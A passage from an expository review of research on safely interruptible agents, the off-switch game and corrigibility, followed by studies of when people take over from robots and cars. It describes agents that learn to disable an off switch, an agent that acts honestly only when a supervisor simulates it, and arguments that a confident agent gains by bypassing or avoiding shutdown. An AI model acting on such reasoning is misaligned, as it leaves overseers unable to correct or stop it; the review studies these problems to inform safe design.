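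When several agents learn side by side, each can also learn from interruptions of the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he does not dare when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the long-run test with a requirement on each step. The agents must keep exploring everything, and the way they update their estimates must not depend on the interruptions. Q-learning meets this requirement if every agent observes all the agents' actions. It fails if each observes only its own, because an agent cannot distinguish another agent's interruption from bad luck. The remedy is to signal at every step whether any agent was interrupted, and to discard the steps where one was. Discarding these steps is safe in their model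 because interruptions depend on the situation and the actions, not on how the step turns out.

### Tests on small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory on two then-recent learning agents. An agent has to cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. The only route leads through a corridor with an interruption tile. Half the time, the tile holds the agent in place until the run ends, and the agent keeps losing points. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour to a button that disables the interruption.

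A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy agent descended from Q-learning, did not. This matches the theory, but Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow first. They made it learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one, and they removed one of its usual components, which learns from several steps at a time and so makes the agent partly on-policy. The standard version might not give the same result.

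An agent sometimes should take overrides into account, as another grid from Leike and colleagues shows. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to some gold, but drinking it makes most of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued each situation by the best policy it could follow if it controlled all its moves, even those the whisky would make random. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update instead, it walked around the flask.

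*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) puts both grids into one framework, the modified-action Markov decision process. It adds one rule to the standard model of a learning task, which determines the executed action from the agent's policy and the current situation. The rule can represent an operator's override, a damaged motor or the whisky. It can also depend on the agent's whole policy, as it would if a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act.

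Langlois and Everitt built a test around such a supervisor. The agent can do a task in a simulation, where honest work earns 0 and cheating earns 1, or in reality, where honest work earns 2 and cheating earns 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3 points. They compared four algorithms on this test and on simplified versions of the two grids. "Virtual Sarsa" corresponds to Safe-Sarsa, and "empirical Sarsa" to ordinary Sarsa. Evolution strategies, another of the four, try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward.

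| Algorithm | Behaviour under the simulating supervisor | Reward | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, cheats and gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, cheats and gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in the simulation and cheats there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Cheats in reality, works honestly when simulated | 3 | Yes | No |

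Each algorithm learned the same behaviour under the supervisor in all 100 of its training runs. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it ignores overrides as Q-learning does, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't explain which algorithms ignore them. Langlois and Everitt trace the difference to what each algorithm optimises. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa look for the policy that would be best if every chosen action took effect. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account but not the one that may replace its current action, so it avoids places where overrides happen. Evolution strategies count only the reward received, so they find any trick that increases it, including behaviour staged for the supervisor.

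None of the four both leaves the off switch alone and avoids the whisky. A designer can get both from Q-learning by choosing which actions to log. If the log records the executed action when an operator overrides the agent, the agent ignores the override. If it records the intended action when whisky changes what the agent does, the agent treats that effect as part of the world and avoids it. This works only when the override depends only on the situation and the action chosen there, so it would not work for the simulating supervisor. Someone also has to decide in advance which overrides the agent should ignore and which it should treat as part of the world.

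### Language models

Developers train many language models with policy-gradient methods, which make outputs more likely if they led to high reward. Leike and colleagues class these methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, and A2C, which disabled the switch, is one of them. In the warehouse, trips outside would earn 0.5 on average and sorting would earn 0.6, so such a method would shift the robot towards sorting. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every method that searches directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

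Two later papers apply the modified-action framework to language models, although the interventions they study are suggestions, not stops. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) proves that a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers is optimal only if nobody modifies its actions, which in a conversation means that others take its words exactly as intended. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) argues that standard training leaves a model inclined to ignore the suggestions it receives while a group solves a puzzle.

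Nath and Krishnaswamy consider this a defect because some suggestions are good. During policy-gradient training, they penalize the model for departing from how it would respond if told that the suggestion would not help. In their tests, models trained this way solved the puzzles better and agreed more with their partners.

Language models, however, may not ignore stops. The argument about standard training applies to a model that is already optimal for the task without interventions. A model rewarded on runs that people actually cut short does not necessarily learn that optimal behavior, as happened with A2C. Neither paper gives a counterpart to the Q-learning theorem for policy-gradient training on human stops.

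The closest practical parallel involves automatic stops rather than human ones. When a language model's answer exceeds a length limit, the training program cuts it off. Developers must then decide whether to penalise the answer or mask it, which means leaving it out of learning. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a large-scale training system, points out that a penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Masking made the system's training much more stable.

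*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that masking worked better when the limit was about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), but penalties worked better when it was about 32,000. It also notes that another project, Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit from masking at the lower limit. A plausible explanation for the difference between the two limits is that a tight limit cuts off many good answers, while a generous one mostly cuts off unproductive ones. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, likewise reports that at higher limits masking mainly removes unproductive answers. If so, a learner should learn only from stops that are strong evidence about the quality of the work.

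### An agent that repeats its mistakes

The main objection to Orseau and Armstrong is that an agent that learns nothing from being stopped will keep doing whatever made people stop it. The robot isn't at fault when it is stopped because of rain, but the operator who stops the arm above the tiles objects to its route. An arm that learns off-policy will keep choosing that route, so the operator has to catch every attempt, and the first one they miss may break a cup.

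*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, found that the more cut-off answers the developers masked, the faster answers lengthened and the closer they came to the limit. Masking every cut-off answer can also leave too little to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which good answers were often long, so masking discarded most of the data and learning stalled. The remedy was to raise the limit so that the good answers could finish.

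Defenders can reply that the designer should correct such faults in another way. If the arm keeps swinging the cup over the tiles, the reward function is wrong, and the designer can add the missing penalty for a broken cup. Leike and colleagues suggest training a separate model of what people want, which could teach an agent, among other things, that disabling an interruption mechanism is bad. Langlois and Everitt add that repeated mistakes can be useful. Under the simulating supervisor, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned the least and evolution strategies earned the most. But Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may still be the best choice, because they kept getting caught, which made the fault in the reward function obvious, while evolution strategies left it hidden.

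This is a good reply where people watch closely and each mistake does little harm. It also leaves the designer to interpret stops, and the designer, unlike the learning algorithm, can tell whether a stop was due to a rainstorm or a bad route. But the designer has to find out why people pressed the button, which the logs described earlier rarely record, and until then the operator is the only safeguard.

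The reply does not help with stops that the agent should plan for. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people switch off at two o'clock every night. Its owner would want it to leave its work in good order first, but an arm that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to put the cup down before two. They concede that planned stops like this may need a completely different solution.

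## Accepting a stop because the person may know better

An agent that acts as though nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to resist the stop button or to want one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a reason for an agent to want one. Suppose the agent's goal is to do what the operator wants, but it isn't sure what that is. Pressing the button then gives the agent information it lacks, and an agent that disabled the button would sometimes go ahead with things the operator would have prevented.

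The paper answers an older argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that the conclusion doesn't follow if the agent also has other goals, such as respecting people's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further and make the person's preferences the agent's only goal.

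### The off-switch game

The agent moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the operator, for example by disabling the button. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means that it announces the action, waits, and lets the operator either allow the action or press the button. The action is worth U to the operator, who knows U. The agent has only a probability distribution over U. The agent's incentive to defer is

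Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the agent's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the operator allows an action worth U, so the probability of a stop is 1 − π(U). The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better of the other two options.

A rational operator allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is then never negative. It is positive whenever the agent is not certain whether the action is good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. This is because deferring yields the same as acting when the action is good, and 0 instead of a loss when it is bad.

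The proof depends on the operator's choice being connected to U. If the operator switched the agent off at random half the time, the expected payoff from waiting would be the average of the payoffs from acting and not acting, which can't exceed the higher of the two. An agent that believes its operator's choices are unrelated to U therefore gains nothing by leaving the off button enabled.

### How reliable the person has to be

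Suppose the arm is about to carry the cup along the counter. The trip is worth +3 if the operator cares most about the cup, and −2 if the operator cares most about time, because the slow trip holds up other work. The arm assigns a probability of 0.6 to the operator caring most about the cup. Acting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2, or 1.0 on average. Deferring to an operator who always judges correctly is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8 on average, because the operator would prevent the loss.

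Now suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the trip is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 3 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 2 × e = 1.8 − 2.6e

This is more than 1.0 as long as e is below about 31 per cent. The limit falls quickly as the arm becomes more confident that the operator wants the trip:

| Arm's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
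|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 2.75 | 2.85 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 2.95 | 2.97 | 0.7% |

The game also has no penalty for asking. If waiting for an answer reduced the payoff by 0.2, an arm with a confidence of 0.95 would do better to bypass even a perfect judge.

An agent that is certain of U has nothing to learn from the operator, so deferring is worse than acting on its own if there is any chance the operator will make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the person's rationality is limited, the agent leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because only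 the car knows what it should do.

For people who make occasional mistakes, they work out the incentive when the agent's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

C is the event that the operator overrules the agent's best guess, and π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The first term is what the operator's judgement adds, and it shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes certain how good the action is. The second term is what the agent would lose if the operator overruled it at random.

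*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) objects that bell curves and this pattern of human error are often unnatural assumptions. It models an unreliable person as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and shows that five numbers determine what the agent should do, whatever distribution its beliefs follow. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case.

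Their version allows the operator's two kinds of mistake to have different rates. Let e₁ be the chance that the operator stops a good trip and e₂ the chance that they allow a bad one. At a confidence of 0.6, the arm should defer if 1.8e₁ + 0.8e₂ is below 0.8. At 0.95, it should defer if 2.85e₁ + 0.1e₂ is below 0.1. The confident arm should therefore defer to an operator who misses nearly every bad trip, provided they never stop a good one. But if the operator catches every bad trip and also stops 4 per cent of the good ones, the arm should bypass them. Needless stops count more heavily against deferring than missed bad trips do, and an arm whose model covers only cups and delays would count a stop at the end of a shift as needless.

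### Learning uses up the uncertainty

An agent that learns from stops becomes more confident, so each stop can weaken its reason to accept the next. Suppose the operator decides wrongly 20 per cent of the time. At a confidence of 0.6, deferring on the counter trip is worth 1.28 and acting is worth 1.0, so the arm does not interfere with the button.

Before the arm tries the counter, however, it swings out over the tiles and the operator stops it. An operator who cares most about the cup would stop it 80 per cent of the time, and one who cares most about time would do so 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator cares most about the cup rises from 0.6 to 0.86. Carrying the cup along the counter without asking is now worth 2.29, while deferring is worth 2.0. The stop has corrected the arm's fault, but it has also removed the arm's incentive to accept a stop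 on the new route.

If the operator pressed the button during the counter trip, the arm would still learn something, and its confidence would fall back to 0.6. But the trip is worth 1.0 at that confidence, so an arm free to choose would carry on. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) distinguishes learning a person's answer, which leaves the agent free to decide what to do, from deferring, which binds it to the answer. If an agent maximises expected value and is certain to update by Bayes' rule, learning the answer never lowers its expected value, but deferring to the answer can.

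In Neth's example, an assistant is 90 per cent sure its owner would like an expensive hotel. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking. The problem remains with a more reliable owner, because at any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident assistant stops deferring.

One reply is that the assistant is right not to ask, because its owner is better off on average if its beliefs are sound. Neth accepts this for an agent with reasonable starting beliefs. But the off-switch game was appealing because engineers wouldn't need to specify people's preferences correctly in advance. Now they would need to specify the agent's starting beliefs about those preferences correctly, which is presumably just as hard.

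The arm may also stay uncertain for longer than the example suggests, because the calculation assumes that the operator cares about the same thing every day. If the operator's priorities change with the workload, or new objects keep arriving, the arm can infer less from past stops about the next trip.

Engineers could instead keep the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulation that this strengthened the incentive to defer but made the agent less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

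### Should a robot obey?

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, treat the decline in deference as a drawback that may be worth accepting. Their example is a self-driving car, which should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a person gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The orders reveal something about what the person wants, but some are poor. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its average estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person isn't perfectly rational. As the robot learns, its obedience falls until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. The worse the person's orders, the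 more the robot can gain from disobeying them in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn from them.

These guarantees assume that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, if an operator stopped an arm because a cup was dirty, an arm with no concept of a dirty cup would treat the stop as an error. A robot whose model had unnecessary features obeyed more than it needed to but still ended up doing better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

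They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own judgment. It then checks how many of them it would have followed if it had estimated the person's preferences from each order alone. A robot with an adequate model should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. A robot that fails the test keeps obeying. In simulation, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

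Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that a programming error can make the test itself fail. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose a robot's software records "shut down" and "pause" as the same action, and the robot always pauses. It would predict every order correctly, pass the test, and then never shut down.

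Carey's main example is a sign error. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have reversed a sign, which makes the agent mistake the −50 for +54. The faulty agent is still uncertain about what the person wants, but under every possibility it considers, the risky action looks better than the safe one or shutting down, so no order can make it choose otherwise. Overall, the −50 outcome happens 5 per cent of the time because of this error. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, more than an agent can ever earn in the game.

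In this case a hard-wired stop works even though uncertainty fails. If the agent must shut down on command, the operator can order the safe action and stop the agent if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. However, the faulty agent may find a way to avoid the situations where the button works. Rewarding it for shutting down can make it shut down when nothing is wrong. Riedl and Harrison warned against compensating an agent by the wrong amount, but even the right amount fails if avoiding the button benefits the agent slightly. Carey concludes that engineers need a small shutdown module that they can verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove it.

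The off-switch game relies on the agent's beliefs about what people want, even though the button is there in case those beliefs are wrong, so a defender can't just say that every safety mechanism assumes some working parts. *Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions under which an agent of this kind shuts down when it should, including that the person never requests a needless shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

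### Fully updated deference

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the button is the agent's only source of information about its objective, which they acknowledge is an important limit. An agent with other sources might disable the button, learn what it needs, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, besides well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

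Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. Suppose an agent considers two incompatible goals equally likely to be the right one. If it guesses, it scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 0.7, because they are less capable than the agent but know what they want. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing. The agent could also avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for a score of 1. This beats shutting down unless studying people lowers the score by 0.3 or more.

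Even before its learning is complete, an agent has a reason to avoid being shut down if it can predict that it will eventually learn enough to act alone.

Arbital argues that making the agent believe it can't learn which goal is right would remove its reason to defer. The agent defers because it believes that what people do depends on which goal is right, which means it can learn by watching them. If no observation could settle which goal is right, the agent would simply pursue the average of the possible goals, as if that were a fixed goal. To still accept being stopped, it would need to believe that its reasoning will go wrong even after it accounts for the attempted shutdown, and Arbital offers no worked-out way to build such an agent.

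Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell replied that staying on to observe is itself an action, and that if it could do any harm, for instance because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot should announce it and let people decide. He added that an agent could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the better ones from the start. Even if they had ruled out the exactly right goal, he argued, one that captured 99.9 per cent of what people want would probably still serve people better than their own efforts.

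Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. He expects any learning rule people can currently write to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an agent that nobody needed to stop, but that agent still wouldn't let anyone stop it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is over whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

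Russell's reply is convincing if the agent's model includes the truth as a possibility. But people most need a stop button when the model is wrong, and Carey's sign error shows that an agent can be uncertain about many things and still leave out the one that matters. The arm's behaviour after a single stop also shows that the problem doesn't require superhuman intelligence, although an arm bolted to a bench may be unable to act on its incentive.

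### When the agent knows things the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, but a programmer supervising a coding agent often doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person lacks some of the agent's information, the agent may have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person with the same goals.

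In their example, an agent has code for deleting a user's files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
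| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user can't tell which code it has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The agent gives up a chance to be stopped when a mistake would do little harm, and the user can now tell from a request that the code is the dangerous kind.

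Giving the user more information can mean that the agent should ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent should always ask if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the agent should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, because the user's better knowledge makes this better division of labour possible. Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication can have the same effect. In some games, adding one message to those the agent can send takes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

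Full communication avoids the conflict. If the agent can tell the user which code it has, the user can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for an average payoff of 2. This is another reason for coding agents to show commands before running them. However, the pair would also average 2 if the user told the agent the version number and let the agent decide. So maximising the shared payoff doesn't favour human control when either side could decide equally well.

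Some later work does not rely on uncertainty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models oversight without having the agent learn the person's reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent separate objectives in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh keeping the off switch working. An arm built this way would accept a stop on the counter no matter how sure it was that the operator had made a mistake.

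## When and why people take over from robots and cars

Most of the methods described so far depend on a guess about what makes a person step in. RLIF's simulated supervisors, for example, mostly reacted to single bad actions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), which teaches a robot when to ask for help, similarly assumes that a person is unlikely to intervene when the robot does exactly what they would have done, and likely to intervene otherwise. If so, a takeover is evidence against one action. Studies of real people only partly support this assumption.

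### Eight people and a simulated arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the assumption before they designed Q-OIL, the method that adds a bonus for corrections. Eight people who already knew how to control a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. They watched it from two camera views and could take control with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 trajectories and 200,000 steps, and people had control for about 40,000 of those.

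To judge the actions, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with estimates of how valuable each situation and action was. The arm earned a reward only for finishing, and discounting made a later finish worth less, so a situation's value roughly measures how far the arm was from success.

If people reacted to single bad actions, the arm's actions at takeovers should have looked worse than its other actions. They looked almost the same. What differed was the progress over the previous k steps:

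progress = V(s now) − V(s k steps ago)

People tended to take over after V, the estimated value of a situation, had levelled off or fallen. This pattern held for every participant and every task. For example, a robot arm that hovers beside the shelf and nudges the cup left and right makes no serious mistake at any one step, since it could still finish with its next movement, but the operator takes over after a few seconds.

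The set-up may have encouraged this result. Participants first learned the study's rules for intervening, and Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants stepped in when they judged the arm unsuccessful or too slow. If the instructions suggested that standard, people may partly have been following it. The arm was also simulated, so it couldn't injure anyone, which removed one of the main reasons for a sudden takeover.

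People who supervised an exploring robot gave similar reasons for intervening in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). Novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping. One participant gave the robot a certain amount of time to recover, and an experienced participant intervened because the robot was navigating inefficiently.

The second finding from the simulated arm is that people acted less efficiently when correcting it than when giving ordinary demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how many steps the arm would need to finish after the person's action and divided that by the number it would need after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations, where 1 is perfect. About 83 per cent of corrections made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 per cent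 moved the arm further from success. Errors in these estimates may exaggerate the difference, because corrections often start in awkward positions that a good policy rarely reaches. Even so, the person's action was better than the arm's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant.

Thirdly, people often steered towards a different solution from the one the arm eventually learned. Where people had intervened, the final policy preferred other actions, with higher estimated values. Since people and the final policy both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that they were doing the task in different ways, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides. This is the least secure of the three findings, because the same gap in value would appear if people had the same plan as the arm but carried it out more slowly.

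### Predicting the next takeover

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the first finding into a model of when people intervene:

P(takeover) = α if progress over the last k steps is below δ, and β otherwise

They set α and β from how often people intervened in the recordings. They then tried every k from 1 to 32 steps and a range of thresholds δ, and kept the pair that best balanced missed takeovers against false predictions. A single setting served all participants and tasks. On recordings that they had held back, they compared the model with two others:

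| Model | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the rate people intervened | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Single bad actions | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Stalled progress predicted takeovers best of the three, but more than four out of five of its predictions were wrong. Bad actions also predicted takeovers better than chance, so the old assumption has some support. The comparison didn't include Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, in which people respond to what they expect the robot to do next.

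The model is mainly meant to replace people in experiments, so it matters more whether those experiments identify the right learning algorithm. Four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. They then repeated the experiment with simulated supervisors, whose corrections came from a half-trained policy. The supervisor that intervened when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real people. The one that responded to single bad actions made HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, look too good, and random interventions did the same for HIL-SERL.

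A perfect match is unlikely to be luck, because six algorithms can be ranked in 720 ways. But two of the six were versions of Q-OIL, and two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time available, so the order of those two means little. Four people and two tasks are also a small basis for choosing how to test every later method.

A single model of when people take over may not fit everyone. In *I3L*, three operators with different levels of experience each trained a robot to hang up mugs. In the first round, one had control for 34.6 per cent of the time and the other two for about 16 per cent. After three rounds, the cumulative shares were 19.9, 14.7 and 11.8 per cent. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats how early or late people correct a robot's movement as evidence of their goal, drawing on 3,585 corrections from 120 people.

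### Why drivers take over

A driver has reasons for taking over that a person supervising an arm on a single task does not, such as wanting to turn left. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with assistance systems, and sorted them by what the car was doing:

| Situation | Takeovers | Share |
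|---|---|---|
| Keeping its lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38.5% |
| Turning | 4,192 | 25.5% |
| Stopping for a traffic light or sign | 3,090 | 18.8% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 15.7% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 1.5% |

Sixty per cent of the takeovers came with a turn, a lane change or a stop that the driver may well have planned. Many assistance systems can't perform these manoeuvres. In those cases, a takeover shows where the driver wants to go or what the system can't do, and the driver may have had no complaint about how it was driving. The labels are also imperfect. When the research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79 per cent of the time. The recordings also include some cases in which the system switched itself off.

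Video can't show a motive, so Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, asked drivers to explain each intervention aloud. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week with a system that controls speed but not steering. They intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes. With every driver weighted equally, these were the reasons:

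| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic that the system was not designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor data | 12.3% |
| Accidental input | 2.3% |
| Unknown or other | 3.7% |

Most of the preferences were about speed. For example, drivers wanted to go slightly over the limit or enter a roundabout faster. Roughly a fifth of all interventions changed the set speed on a straight road but left the system driving, so they were not strictly takeovers. Preferences also varied a great deal between drivers. Six drivers accounted for over 80 per cent of the cases where someone wanted to slow down later for a lower speed limit.

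Distrust and discomfort are more prominent when drivers talk about systems that also steer. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 Tesla users and counted how often they mentioned each reason for a disengagement. They mentioned expecting the system to fail 138 times, bad weather 75 times, passengers' discomfort 28 times, enjoyment of manual driving 17 times and a wrong route 15 times. Some drivers could not say why they had switched the system off. These figures count mentions, not takeovers on the road, and Nordhoff recruited the participants, who were mostly male, from online communities.

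In the survey *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, 76 per cent of drivers reported disengaging the system when they didn't trust it, and 68 per cent when driving was fun. Only 22 per cent did so when they noticed they were getting sleepy.

Habit and place also affect when people take over. Porsche's researchers found that drivers consistently intervened at particular curves on their commutes but not at similar curves elsewhere. A general rule about curves would therefore misrepresent what they wanted.

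Danger causes some takeovers. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases with signs of danger, such as a small safety margin or hard braking, and in 43 per cent of them the car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. Drivers were more likely to take over if, during the previous second, the car had closed in faster than a model of human braking predicted. This is the clearest sign in the driving data that people respond to what the car has just done wrong. But adding the comparison with human braking to the current speed and distance improved predictions of takeovers only slightly.

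### What disengagement reports count

Official statistics are less informative about motives than these studies. California has long required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or another concern. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the latest reports cover more than 9 million miles of testing. They exclude simulations, private roads, testing in other states and commercial services that run under deployment permits. They also exclude assistance systems that a driver must constantly supervise, so neither Porsche's commuters nor Nordhoff's Tesla users would appear in them.

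Campaigners and journalists often use disengagement reports to score self-driving cars. Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before. The cars may have got worse, but harder routes or more cautious safety drivers could also explain the drop. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things.

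California is now replacing these reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and collisions. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old requirement covered every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and gave no meaningful insight into safety. A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. This is sensible for a safety regulator, but it leaves out cases where a driver takes over from a fully working car because it is about to merge rudely. Such a takeover may reveal more about what people want than one prompted by a broken sensor.

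### Takeovers as training data for cars

Developers also use takeovers to change how cars drive. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed controller from Porsche that learns each driver's preferences on a particular road. After a trip, the controller averages its planned speed with the speed the driver chose during pedal interventions, because people tend to overreact when they correct a car. It uses the smoothed result on the next trip.

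In a simulator, 43 drivers used the ordinary controller first and then the one that learned. The share of driving time affected by interventions fell from 55 to 23 per cent, and general satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. The satisfaction scores matter because drivers might also intervene less if they had given up on correcting the car. Since everyone used the ordinary controller first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

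The controller also learned from accidental presses, which drivers found irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues therefore propose classifying the reason for each intervention and learning only from interventions that a driver repeats in the same place.

Other researchers train the model that plans the car's whole path. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses 11,162 takeovers from real roads and treats the driver's response as imperfect evidence of whether an earlier plan needed to change and how. This raised the model's success rate from 70.9 to 81.6 per cent, while copying the drivers directly raised it to 75.3 per cent. This fits the finding that corrections contain useful information but are poor examples to copy. *TakeAD* (2025) combines the two approaches by training the model first to copy experts' takeovers, then to favour the experts' choices in the situations that led to those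 takeovers.

### Which earlier steps to blame

People need time to react, so the action just before a takeover is often not the one that caused it. Suppose a car fails to brake for a van that is slowing down. The first two times in this timeline are invented. The others come from different groups of takeovers in Wang and Zhou's recordings, so they do not describe one typical event.

| Time | What happens |
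|---|---|
| −1.5 s | The car should start braking but doesn't |
| −0.8 s | The driver notices |
| −0.08 s | The driver starts to brake or steer (median) |
| 0 s | The assistance system disengages |
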